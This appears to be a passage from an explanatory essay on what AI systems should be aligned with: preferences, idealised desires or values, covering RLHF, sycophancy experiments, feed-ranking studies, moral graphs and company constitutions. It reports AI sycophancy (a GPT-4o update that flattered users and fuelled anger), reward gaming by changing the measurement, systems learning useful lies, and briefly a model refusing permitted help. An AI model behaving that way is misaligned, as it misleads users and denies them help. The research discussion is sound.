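Suppose Colin asks the street's system how to get rid of the family. Reply A politely declines, and reply B drafts a series of complaints. If the reward model initially scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, it predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. But eight out of ten raters pick A. If this were the only pair, training would move the scores until r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which makes the predicted probability 0.8. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model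 writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

The raters are judging quality, not reporting what they want for themselves, since none of them lives on the street. If their instructions ask for the more honest reply, they are applying a value, but the reward model receives only their choice and not the reason for it. It also can't distinguish eight raters who are certain of A and two who are certain of B from ten raters who would each pick A four times in five, because both groups produce a score difference of 1.39.

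A thumbs-up from a user is closer to a record of a satisfied desire, because she is rating a reply she asked for. The final stage of training, reinforcement learning, needs no new evidence about people. It trains the language model to produce replies that score well, which may include replies unlike any that a rater saw.

### Wanting and erring

Both formulas treat mistakes as random, but real mistakes often follow a pattern. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A method that models all mistakes as random will count a regular mistake as a preference.

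The obvious remedy is for the machine to infer a person's mistakes along with her wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

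Even a machine that knew π perfectly would have to work back to both p and R, which is like recovering two numbers from their product. Suppose Ruth signs a petition against the family whenever a neighbour brings one round. At least three explanations fit:

| What Ruth wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Signing is worth +1 and refusing −1 | Takes the action worth most | Signs |
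| Signing is worth −1 and refusing +1 | Takes the action worth least | Signs |
| Signing and refusing are both worth 0 | Signs, whatever the two are worth | Signs |

In the first row she wants the family gone. In the second she wants them to stay and gets it wrong every time. Watching her for longer won't help. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then

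(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so every explanation of everything she would ever do has a mirror image in which she wants the opposite.

Scientists often break such ties with Occam's razor, choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce both the planner and the reward function. The mirror image needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. All three rows of the table are probably simpler than the truth, because an accurate account of Ruth would have to include the size of each of her biases. If a machine acts on a guess based only on her behaviour, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the maximum possible.

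Two opposite readings of the same choice can both be believable, unlike the reading in the second row of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a full house. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win a big pot, and think his confidence means he does have them. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. In practice, we could watch her play when she knew his cards, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, interpreting that hand would also require many assumptions about how people pursue their aims.

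They call such additions normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue them, and no amount of observation supplies them. A designer could choose among several:

| Assumption | What it implies about Ruth's signature | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly choose what they want, and slip at random | She wants the family gone | It turns every regular mistake into a want |
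| People have certain known biases, such as giving in to a visitor at the door | She may want the family to stay | The designer may have left out a bias |
| People err mainly because thinking takes time and effort | It counts for less if she signed in a hurry | Someone can think for years and still be biased |
| People recognise their own mistakes when they look back | Her regret shows that signing was a mistake | Her answer may depend on how somebody puts the question |
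| The process inside her head shows what she was after | It depends on how she reached the decision | Somebody has to know what the parts of the process mean |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes the third assumption and suggests that it could rule out the mirror images. Under this assumption, a machine treats people as making rational use of limited time and attention, and gives more weight to decisions they have considered for longer.

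People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must already share some assumptions like these, though not all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

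A defender of desires can accept the whole result, because the assumption that people mostly pursue what they want isn't a moral principle. Anyone who interprets other people relies on it. The result also gives a designer no reason to switch from desires to values. A machine that tried to learn fairness from how Ruth treats people would need the same sort of assumption to separate her standard from her lapses.

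The assumptions also affect whether a system can recognise its own manipulation. It might show people manipulative adverts and conclude from the sales that they like the products. If it already has a fixed account of what they want, it can classify those purchases as mistakes it caused. Otherwise, it will treat the purchases as evidence of new wants.

### Whether preferences are the target

Preferentism is the view that preferences adequately represent human values and are what AI should satisfy. Tan and colleagues divide it into four theses and object to each.

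| Thesis | Objection | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent | People err systematically, and they have no ranking for some pairs of options | Ruth may be unable to rank a quiet street against a friendly one |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI by that standard | An agent can be rational without ranking everything, and the standard doesn't tell her which preferences are worth having | Colin could maximise perfectly and still want the family gone |
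| A system aligned with one person satisfies her preferences as far as possible | Her preferences change, and they differ between contexts | Ruth may prefer one thing at her window and another on a residents' committee |
| A system aligned with many people satisfies their preferences taken together | The total may not track welfare or what is acceptable, and people gain by misreporting | If nine neighbours claim a strength of 3, their 18 becomes 27 |

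Part of the first objection concerns reward functions, which add up a score for each step. Whether it is good to water a neighbour's plants on Friday may depend on a promise made on Monday. A sum of scores can capture this only if the machine's description of Friday includes the promise, so an engineer must know in advance which parts of the past matter.

The second objection is a reply to a well-known argument that a rational agent must rank every pair of options. Suppose again that careers A and B are on a par, and that A⁺ is A with slightly better pay. Someone with no preference between A⁺ and B might swap A⁺ for B and then B for A, ending up with worse pay than she started with. But she can avoid this without ranking every pair if she refuses any option worse than one she has already turned down.

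On the third thesis, a designer might try to respect context by giving an assistant a separate reward for each instruction and letting it add them up. The assistant would then earn more reward by persuading its user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. Tan and colleagues prefer a system that ranks outcomes within each context but not across contexts, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. Their discussion is broad and brief, and they don't claim to have decisively refuted any of the four theses.

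Their deepest objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. They model a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates her options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness. She then weighs the results against each other where she can, which gives her a preference. Finally, she acts on it. A record of preferences contains only the result of the second step.

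Suppose two raters both prefer a reply that tells Colin plainly and politely that the system won't help him. One likes its honesty and the other its good manners. They make the same choices until they have to compare a blunt truth with a polite evasion, and then they disagree. A machine that had only their earlier choices couldn't have predicted the disagreement. Preferences can therefore be evidence of values, but Tan and colleagues deny that preferences can be what a system with a broad role is aligned with. They would align such a system with the standards of a good assistant, on terms agreed by the people affected.

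A preferentist can reply that nobody has ever observed a value. Researchers infer them from choices, ratings and answers to questions, all of which express preferences. To teach a system what a good assistant does, they would presumably have to show people examples and ask which were better, as RLHF already does. If a preference for A over B doesn't reveal the reason, they can collect further preferences between rules or explanations. On this view, researchers have only these proxies, and a designer who claims to aim at something behind them is only adding her own guesses.

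The reply is right about the evidence, but that doesn't mean a system should aim at the evidence. A nurse can read a patient's temperature only from a thermometer, but she doesn't treat a fever by cooling the thermometer. A system trained to raise its score may find it easiest to change the measurement without improving what it measures. The preferentist can point out that a nurse can compare thermometers, while one of Ruth's preferences can be checked only against her other preferences. Both sides then need to know how much what people reward at the time differs from what they approve of by some other measure.

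### When people reward agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with its users or flatter them more than they deserve. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

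OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company relied on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it gives no figures. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Both sides can also cite it as support. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so a stated principle was a better guide than the ratings. But user feedback was also part of why OpenAI reversed the update, so a preferentist can say that later preferences corrected earlier ones.

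Controlled experiments provide better evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that they did. On average, the models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

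The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read one of four disputes adapted from posts on that forum, imagined themselves as the poster, and then read an AI reply. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that approved or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who got approval rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and finds that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do.

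In the live experiment, however, Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may just have disliked being condemned by a machine that had only one side of the story, so the result doesn't show that they prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The experiment also measured what people intended to do about the conflict, not what they did.

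Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a fairer comparison. Their neutral model presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a third model challenged the user. In one study, 500 people talked briefly to all three without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say their chosen model gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging model were more likely to say theirs was the most objective.

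In another of their studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to no AI or to one of the three models, which they talked to 12 times over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic model felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and their general well-being did not differ. Three weeks is too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade, and the researchers had picked topics where uncritical support was likely to do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Both teams used GPT-4o with special instructions, so their experiments compare styles of reply and don't measure how newer models behave.

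*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. Agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. People also judged the agreeable replies to be better.

A high rating can mean different things in these studies. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the sycophantic model as fair, honest or objective, about as often as people who had used the other model. They seem to have wanted honest advice and misjudged whether they were getting it. They rated the model's quality by a standard they probably do hold, but they judged it wrongly. A theory of idealised desires can deal with this, since the participants might well lower their ratings if they knew how the model worked.

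Many participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to feel understood, and did. It is much less clear that they made a mistake. Another 228 people, asked beforehand what kinds of support they wanted, valued emotional support from friends and family more than from AI, but that doesn't prove anyone would object to getting it from AI as well. Neither team told people about the effects of sycophancy and then asked them to choose again, so the experiments show that ratings differ from other things people care about, but not what people would endorse on reflection.

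### The feeds people get and the feeds they ask for

Social media companies face the same problem with much more data. Their algorithms typically predict which posts a user will like, share or linger over, and rank those first. This treats engagement as a revealed preference. Researchers can compare that ranking with what users say they want.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

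Across all tweets, people wanted the algorithm's selection very slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary). But they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's engagement-based feed, so time spent and stated wishes favoured different feeds on politics.

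The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. If these readers value civility, they didn't apply it to both sides when rating individual tweets, so a feed based on their ratings follows their desires more closely than any generalised value. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side, but the researchers had chosen the tie-breaking standard themselves.

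Every participant in this audit rated tweets from both feeds, but nobody used a different feed for a longer period, such as a month. The third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already picked for engagement. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A quick yes or no about a tweet is also not the same as a considered judgement.

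The gap looks wider when people can build a whole feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to curate their own news feeds, then compared these with a feed ranked for engagement from the same pool of items. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants also said they wanted politically diverse perspectives, whereas the Twitter users had mostly rejected the other side's tweets. The two studies involved different people, but the same person could easily want diversity in general and dislike most examples of it. A designer would have to decide which preference to follow.

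Other researchers have let users work with values directly. In *Alexandria* (2025), users could raise or lower values in their own feeds. They often raised knowledge (72.3%), usefulness (56.8%) and wisdom (54.5%), and often lowered collectivism (43.2%) and adherence to norms (40.9%). These figures show what people choose from a menu of values, but not whether they are happier with the result a month later. In an experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared Twitter's ranking with one based on a value important to them, and were asked which contained more of that value. This tested whether they could recognise the value in a feed, but not whether they wanted it there.

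*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) comes closest to a proper trial. Its browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of five altered rankings. They conclude that re-ranking can reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement. But of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in the summer of 2024, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and the trial recruited only people who did a good part of their browsing on a desktop computer. It also measured success partly by polarisation, which the researchers had chosen to reduce, and a user who enjoys despising the other party might consider the altered feed worse.

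## Giving a system general values, and whose they are

The researchers who re-ranked those feeds chose the standard for judging the result. A designer who doesn't want to decide alone could ask people what they value, but many people answer with single words or slogans, and a slogan like "keep our street decent" can be read in many ways.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes moral graph elicitation as a way round this. An interviewer asks each person what she pays attention to when she makes a choice that matters to her. A larger group then judges which answers are wiser.

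### From a slogan to a graph

The method builds on Taylor's idea of strong evaluation. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. When you pick a restaurant where you can catch up with a close friend, checking that it is open is merely instrumental, but wanting somewhere quiet enough for a proper talk expresses something you value.

In the trial, each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant said what the chatbot should consider in its reply, and an interviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked follow-up questions. If the participant answered with a rule, the interviewer could ask what good thing the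 rule was meant to protect, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so.

The interview ends with a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can edit it until she is satisfied. Three people who say they value honesty might produce three different cards, and a system given only the word "honesty" couldn't distinguish between them. One person attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how a listener could misunderstand her, and the third to whether her words feel true to herself.

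Participants then compare cards. GPT-4 writes a short story about somebody who used to choose by one card and now chooses by another, and participants say whether she became wiser. The researchers use "wiser" to mean that she no longer needs the old value in that context, because the new one captures what was important about it or balances it against something else. If most participants say she did, an arrow goes from the old card to the new one. For example, participants thought it wiser to help a user put her own understanding into words than to hand her a list of viewpoints. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

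The researchers choose the best card for a context with PageRank, a formula devised for ranking web pages, in which each card passes its score along the arrows. For example, in a quarrel between neighbours, sixty people might say it is wiser to hear both sides than to back whoever complained first, and twenty might say it is wiser still to help the neighbours talk to each other. Hearing both sides would win on a count of votes. But if each arrow counts the same and the formula has its usual settings, helping them talk gets 47% of the total score, hearing both sides 34% and backing the complainant 18%. A value that a small group recognises as wiser can therefore win. However, the formula relies on the judgements chaining together, so that helping them talk is also wiser than backing the complainant, and the trial supports this for only one step beyond a direct comparison.

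The trial had 500 participants, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle in which each value ranked above the next. About 89% of participants thought their value was placed fairly, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People who opened with a slogan felt as well represented as anyone else.

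Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at 60 conversations in which someone said she had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more comparisons came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts. The result is encouraging, though it concerns one value and one question.

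Their evidence that values carry over to new situations is weaker. Participants endorsed cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%). But the software had selected the cards most similar to each participant's own, so participants were likely to approve of them wherever they came from. The arrows also depend on stories that GPT-4 wrote to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the trial shows that people liked the process but gives little evidence of how a system would behave.

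The harder problem is that disagreements can disappear. A participant who says that abortion is murder is claiming that a fetus has a right to life. After the interview, she may have a card about helping the girl find someone older and wiser to talk to. She may sincerely value that, and so may people who support abortion rights, but the card leaves out the claim on which they disagreed. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such conflicts are often illusory, because a slogan isn't really a value. This is reasonable if the system only has to advise the girl, but it would be little help to a government deciding whether abortion should be legal.

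An interview with Colin might go equally well. The interviewer could find a wish for a street where people help one another behind "get them out", and his card wouldn't mention the family. But if he insisted that despising them was part of living well, the format wouldn't exclude that view. Excluding it would depend on the other participants refusing to call it wise, and most people on his own street might not refuse.

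A preferentist would point out that these judgements are still preferences, but the cards at least record the reasons behind them. The method also resembles the idealised-desire theories, except that people do the idealising themselves instead of leaving it to an imaginary adviser.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general programme. They also object that preferences leave out people's reasons, and they reject "values-as-text", their term for written principles with no account of what a value is or how values fit together.

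Their example is a model told to be helpful. A student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems, and all three could be called helpful. The model has to work out the principle afresh each time, and nobody can be sure it will reach the same answer twice. If it does harm, its developers can add "but be safe", though they can't predict how the new instruction will interact with the old one.

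Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that distinguish values from passing tastes, addictions and slogans, and include the reasons connecting one value to another. They compare the structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. They describe four ways to set such limits.

| Requirement | Example | Colin's wish to drive the family out |
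|---|---|---|
| A value must have the right subject or form | Being present for a friend counts, but getting rich is only a means | Passes if he considers it part of living well |
| It must connect to real practices | A community accepts a norm and uses it to cooperate | Could pass if the neighbours treat shunning the family as a shared norm |
| It must be fit for its purpose | Honesty is useful from many people's standpoints | Fails, since it does the family no good |
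| It must improve on an earlier value | Respect for a listener explains when to put honesty before tact | Depends on who judges the improvement |

Only the third requirement reliably excludes Colin's wish, because it takes the family's standpoint into account, which is already a generalised value. Edelman and colleagues say that their approach does not impose any single vision of a good life, and it does leave people free to value very different things. But the grammar would have to rule out hostility to protect the family, and that would make it less neutral than the comparison suggests.

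They also argue that better descriptions of values won't help much if institutions then discard them. A person wants real connection, a platform records her as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue. The city could do the same by giving its system a careful account of fairness and then paying the contractor for each complaint closed. The "full stack" in their title therefore covers institutions as well as AI systems. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and their main worked example is the moral graph, which three of them devised.

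### Training on written principles

Most developers who work from values have written them down. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people choose a list of principles that replaces much of the human rating in RLHF. A language model picks which of two replies better fits a principle, and developers use these choices to train the final model.

In an early experiment on how general the principles could be, Kundu, Bai and colleagues compared a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", with principles aimed at particular faults, such as a model saying that it wants power or wants to avoid being switched off (*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, 2023). The largest models generalised well from the single principle and became harmless assistants that expressed no particular interest in power. More detailed principles still gave better control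 over specific kinds of harm.

The experiment used an earlier generation of models, and it measured what they said more than what they would do given the chance. It does suggest that a broad value can guide a model in cases nobody listed, but "what's best for humanity" won't settle questions people disagree on, such as whether to pay for the ramp.

Anthropic has also tried letting the public write the principles. Participants proposed statements online and voted on one another's, and some of the resulting principles are hard to apply, such as "The AI should be fun". Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a conversation about a parent whose son hates taking Ritalin and is bored at school. They asked Claude 2.1 to choose the principle that best applied at each point. Its choices included giving the least impression of medical authority and encouraging life, liberty and personal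 security. Neither offers much guidance on the son's boredom. Klingefjord and colleagues have a rival method and chose this single conversation themselves, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

The companies' own documents have since become much longer. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement. It gives users' desires a lot of weight. Claude is supposed to consider what a person is asking for now, what she hopes to achieve and what unstated standards she expects a good answer to meet. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Anthropic generally wants Claude to respect her choice.

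Honesty overrides what a user wants. Claude is not supposed to tell even white lies, so a novelist who hopes to hear that her dull manuscript is brilliant should get a kind but truthful answer. Anthropic also sets a few absolute limits, including a ban on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. No user can lift these limits, however good their reasons seem.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's firmest rules come first, then the instructions of companies that build products on its models, then those of users. Within those limits, users can change many defaults, such as the tone of the replies. OpenAI wants its models to help people pursue their own goals without steering them towards an agenda. But it also tells the models not to flatter people, and never to help with the gravest harms, even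 if a user asks.

Both companies therefore let desires determine most things within limits set by general values. If the models behave as intended, Colin could get help with a truthful complaint about loud music at three in the morning, but not with inventing complaints to wear the family down. The documents describe the companies' aims, which a model may still not meet.

Edelman and colleagues class both companies' approaches as values-as-text. Anthropic's explanations address part of their criticism, because a model given the reason for a rule can use it when the rule is unclear. Their worry about verification remains, since nobody can prove in advance how a model will apply a long document to a case its writers never considered.

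### Whose values they are

Members of the public did not write either document. A critic can say that "honesty" in a company's constitution is just what some of its employees want. They like candour, and they have the power to make a system candid with everyone. On this view, calling their desire a value wrongly suggests that it has authority over other people's desires, when its holders merely have more control over the system.

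The objection is most serious when the value overrides what a person wants for herself. Suppose an amateur singer asks her AI assistant to tell her before each concert that she has a wonderful voice. She knows she doesn't, but she sings better when she hears it. A system that refuses because honesty is good for her is paternalistic, because it overrides her choice for her own benefit. A system built on desires would give her the compliment. That seems the better answer here, since she has deceived nobody and the compliment works more like a ritual than a lie.

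As with the council that feared lawsuits, a rule's origin doesn't settle whether it is justified. But it matters whether the designers apply the rule to themselves. If the system must be honest in general but may mislead users about the company's own products, the critic's suspicion looks well founded.

Designers who build on desires face this problem too. Somebody has to decide whose desires count, how to compare their strength and whether to include hostile ones, and the residents didn't make those decisions, just as they didn't write the constitution. These replies still leave a more modest complaint unanswered. A resident can agree that fairness matters and still object that a distant company has no right to decide, without asking her, what fairness requires on her street.

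How much this matters depends on how far people differ. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed short answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described how an AI system should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of respondents asked for any other single value.

Even people who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted facts backed by expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question so they could judge for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims they thought others were suppressing. A system can't always satisfy all of them. For example, if it leaves out a fringe theory because experts reject it, the first group will consider it truthful, but the third will call that censorship.

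People disagreed on other matters. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of those who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say), 65% were in favour and 23% against. One opponent described a model that refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Many respondents also wanted one thing by default and another on request, which a choice between two replies can't record.

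These findings need some caution because the respondents were English-speaking online workers, with few from poorer regions. Their answers averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people coding the same answers reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49). The study is also about what people want from a chatbot, which is narrower than what they value. User settings could resolve some of the differences, such as whether an assistant is chatty or formal, but not a dispute over whether the city should treat the family fairly, because the family and the neighbours have to live with the same decision.

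Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the respondents' conversations with AI models. Twelve replies contained factual claims, nine of those replies had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. The numbers are tiny, but they may illustrate why a designer might hold a system to the value people state even when their ratings favour something else. Because users asked for that value, the charge that the designer is imposing it would be less plausible.

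### Principles that different people could accept

Gabriel thinks designers should stop looking for the one true moral theory. Even if they found it, they couldn't expect to persuade everyone that it was true, and building it into powerful systems anyway would be a form of domination. He looks instead for a fair way to choose principles when people will go on disagreeing, and considers three possible methods.

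One way to choose a system's values is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons. A believer may support human rights because life is sacred, and an atheist because they protect people from the state. The two can agree that a system mustn't help anyone commit torture without settling why human rights matter. The rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, though. They would bar a city from sending thugs to a family's door, but they wouldn't help it decide which road to mend first.

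Agreement on words can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed considerably over what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had contributed little.

Gabriel's second way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people know neither their own moral beliefs nor their place in society. Gabriel expects these people to want safe systems and probably some human control, and tentatively suggests that they would prioritise whoever is worst off. The third way is to combine people's actual views, by adding them up or by voting and public discussion. This gives residents a say, but nine neighbours can outvote a family of four unless the family has rights that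 a vote can't remove.

All this assumes that people are free and equal. Colin may not accept that, and if he doesn't, Gabriel's procedure is fair to him but he wouldn't choose it. Any answer to the critic has this limit, because although designers can avoid relying on controversial beliefs about God or the good life, they can't find a principle so neutral that someone who rejects fairness would have to accept it.

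### Standards for each role

Tan and colleagues, whose objections to preferentism came up earlier, would give designers a smaller job. They argue that a system needs only the standards of its particular role, not a complete morality, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A lawyer may argue for one side when a judge may not, without either having the wrong values. In the same way, Colin's personal assistant could put his case as well as possible, while the city's scheduling system would have to be impartial between him and the family.

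They describe a good assistant as one that would not assume it knew what its user wanted and would leave hard choices to her instead of optimising her life. It would give more weight to her values than to a passing request, and it could refuse to harm other people directly.

This answers much of the complaint about paternalism. An assistant that follows the standards of its role has no general licence to improve its user, just as an accountant has none to comment on a client's marriage. It also lets different communities settle on different terms. But the negotiation can fail. If Colin rejects every arrangement that lets the family stay, then either he has a veto or somebody has to call his refusal unreasonable. A family with little money and few allies might also accept poor terms because it could expect nothing better, so the negotiators would need some standard of fair bargaining before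 they began.

### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that a negotiation among people with bad values may simply endorse those values. They share the doubts about preferentism but would set certain minimum standards in advance, which no local preference could lower. A system should solve the user's problem as competently as possible, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. No amount of usefulness justifies an exception to these three constraints, and if no permissible way exists, the system should decline.

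For example, a model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not deceive people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system judged only by results would soon learn to tell useful lies, since patients take their medicine more reliably when they are overconfident in it. They treat this as the mirror image of sycophancy, in which the system lies to win approval rather than to improve the outcome. The honesty constraint forbids both, so it protects people from one kind of paternalism, though it also prevents the system from giving the singer a false compliment.

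If a law requires a model to omit something, they would have it comply as narrowly as it can and disclose the omission where that is allowed. If a law requires the model to state a falsehood, its developers must either break the constraint or leave the market.

Above the floor, they say a system should adapt to local languages, customs and legal systems, and should adapt its advice where reasonable people weigh things differently, such as how much an adult child owes to ageing parents. The one local convention they exclude is imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". They are presumably joking, but a builder who works in feet and inches might see this as a small example of designers' tastes becoming rules.

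The floor gives the family some protection. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" chiefly to mean that rules are predictable and apply to everybody alike, which would rule out moving one household's repairs to the back of the queue or sending it extra inspectors. But if the council passed a general limit on the number of people per house, knowing that only this family exceeded it, the system could apply that rule accurately, honestly and uniformly. Kazeev and Phan say they don't consider every statute just, and they allow for further safety limits, but uniform application alone wouldn't stop the eviction.

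They argue for a floor because many people hold values that few designers would want to spread. They cite an estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment, and surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe is never justifiable. Some of their other figures are weaker evidence. Around nine in ten respondents in four Middle Eastern countries said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but those respondents may disapprove of the practice.

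The example of physical punishment also shows that the floor may settle little. By Kazeev and Phan's count, hitting a child at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model could truthfully tell a parent what the law permits and which punishments other parents use. Kazeev and Phan could reply that competent advice must take account of the evidence that hitting harms children. This is a good answer if the parent wants a healthy child. But if the parent wants obedience, Kazeev and Phan would need to add that the child's health matters whatever the parent wants, which is not one of the four values on their list.

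A critic may add that the floor is a set of Western Enlightenment ideas that Kazeev and Phan mistake for neutral ground. They grant that any defence they give comes from within a tradition, but reply that their standards can be checked against something other than people's opinions. One can check a claim's accuracy against the facts, the competence of advice against its results, and a model's honesty against its own estimates of what is true. One can also check whether officials apply a rule uniformly without asking whether anyone likes it. They say no such check could settle the proper roles of men and women.

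The reply shows that their standards are easier to audit than most, which is an advantage when the designers' good faith is in question. It doesn't show that people must accept those standards. A country could measure how uniformly its officials enforce a cruel law, for example, but that wouldn't make the law binding.

They also argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. If so, people with very different desires all have reason to want the floor, and designers who build it in are hardly imposing a private taste. This argument works well for accuracy and competence, since even Colin wants his facts right, but less well for honesty, because lies often help people get what they want. Kazeev and Phan recognise this in the case of the patients, yet they would forbid a benevolent lie even if a wiser humanity came to approve of it. To defend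 that ban, they have to argue that people are owed the truth, because they can no longer appeal to what people want.
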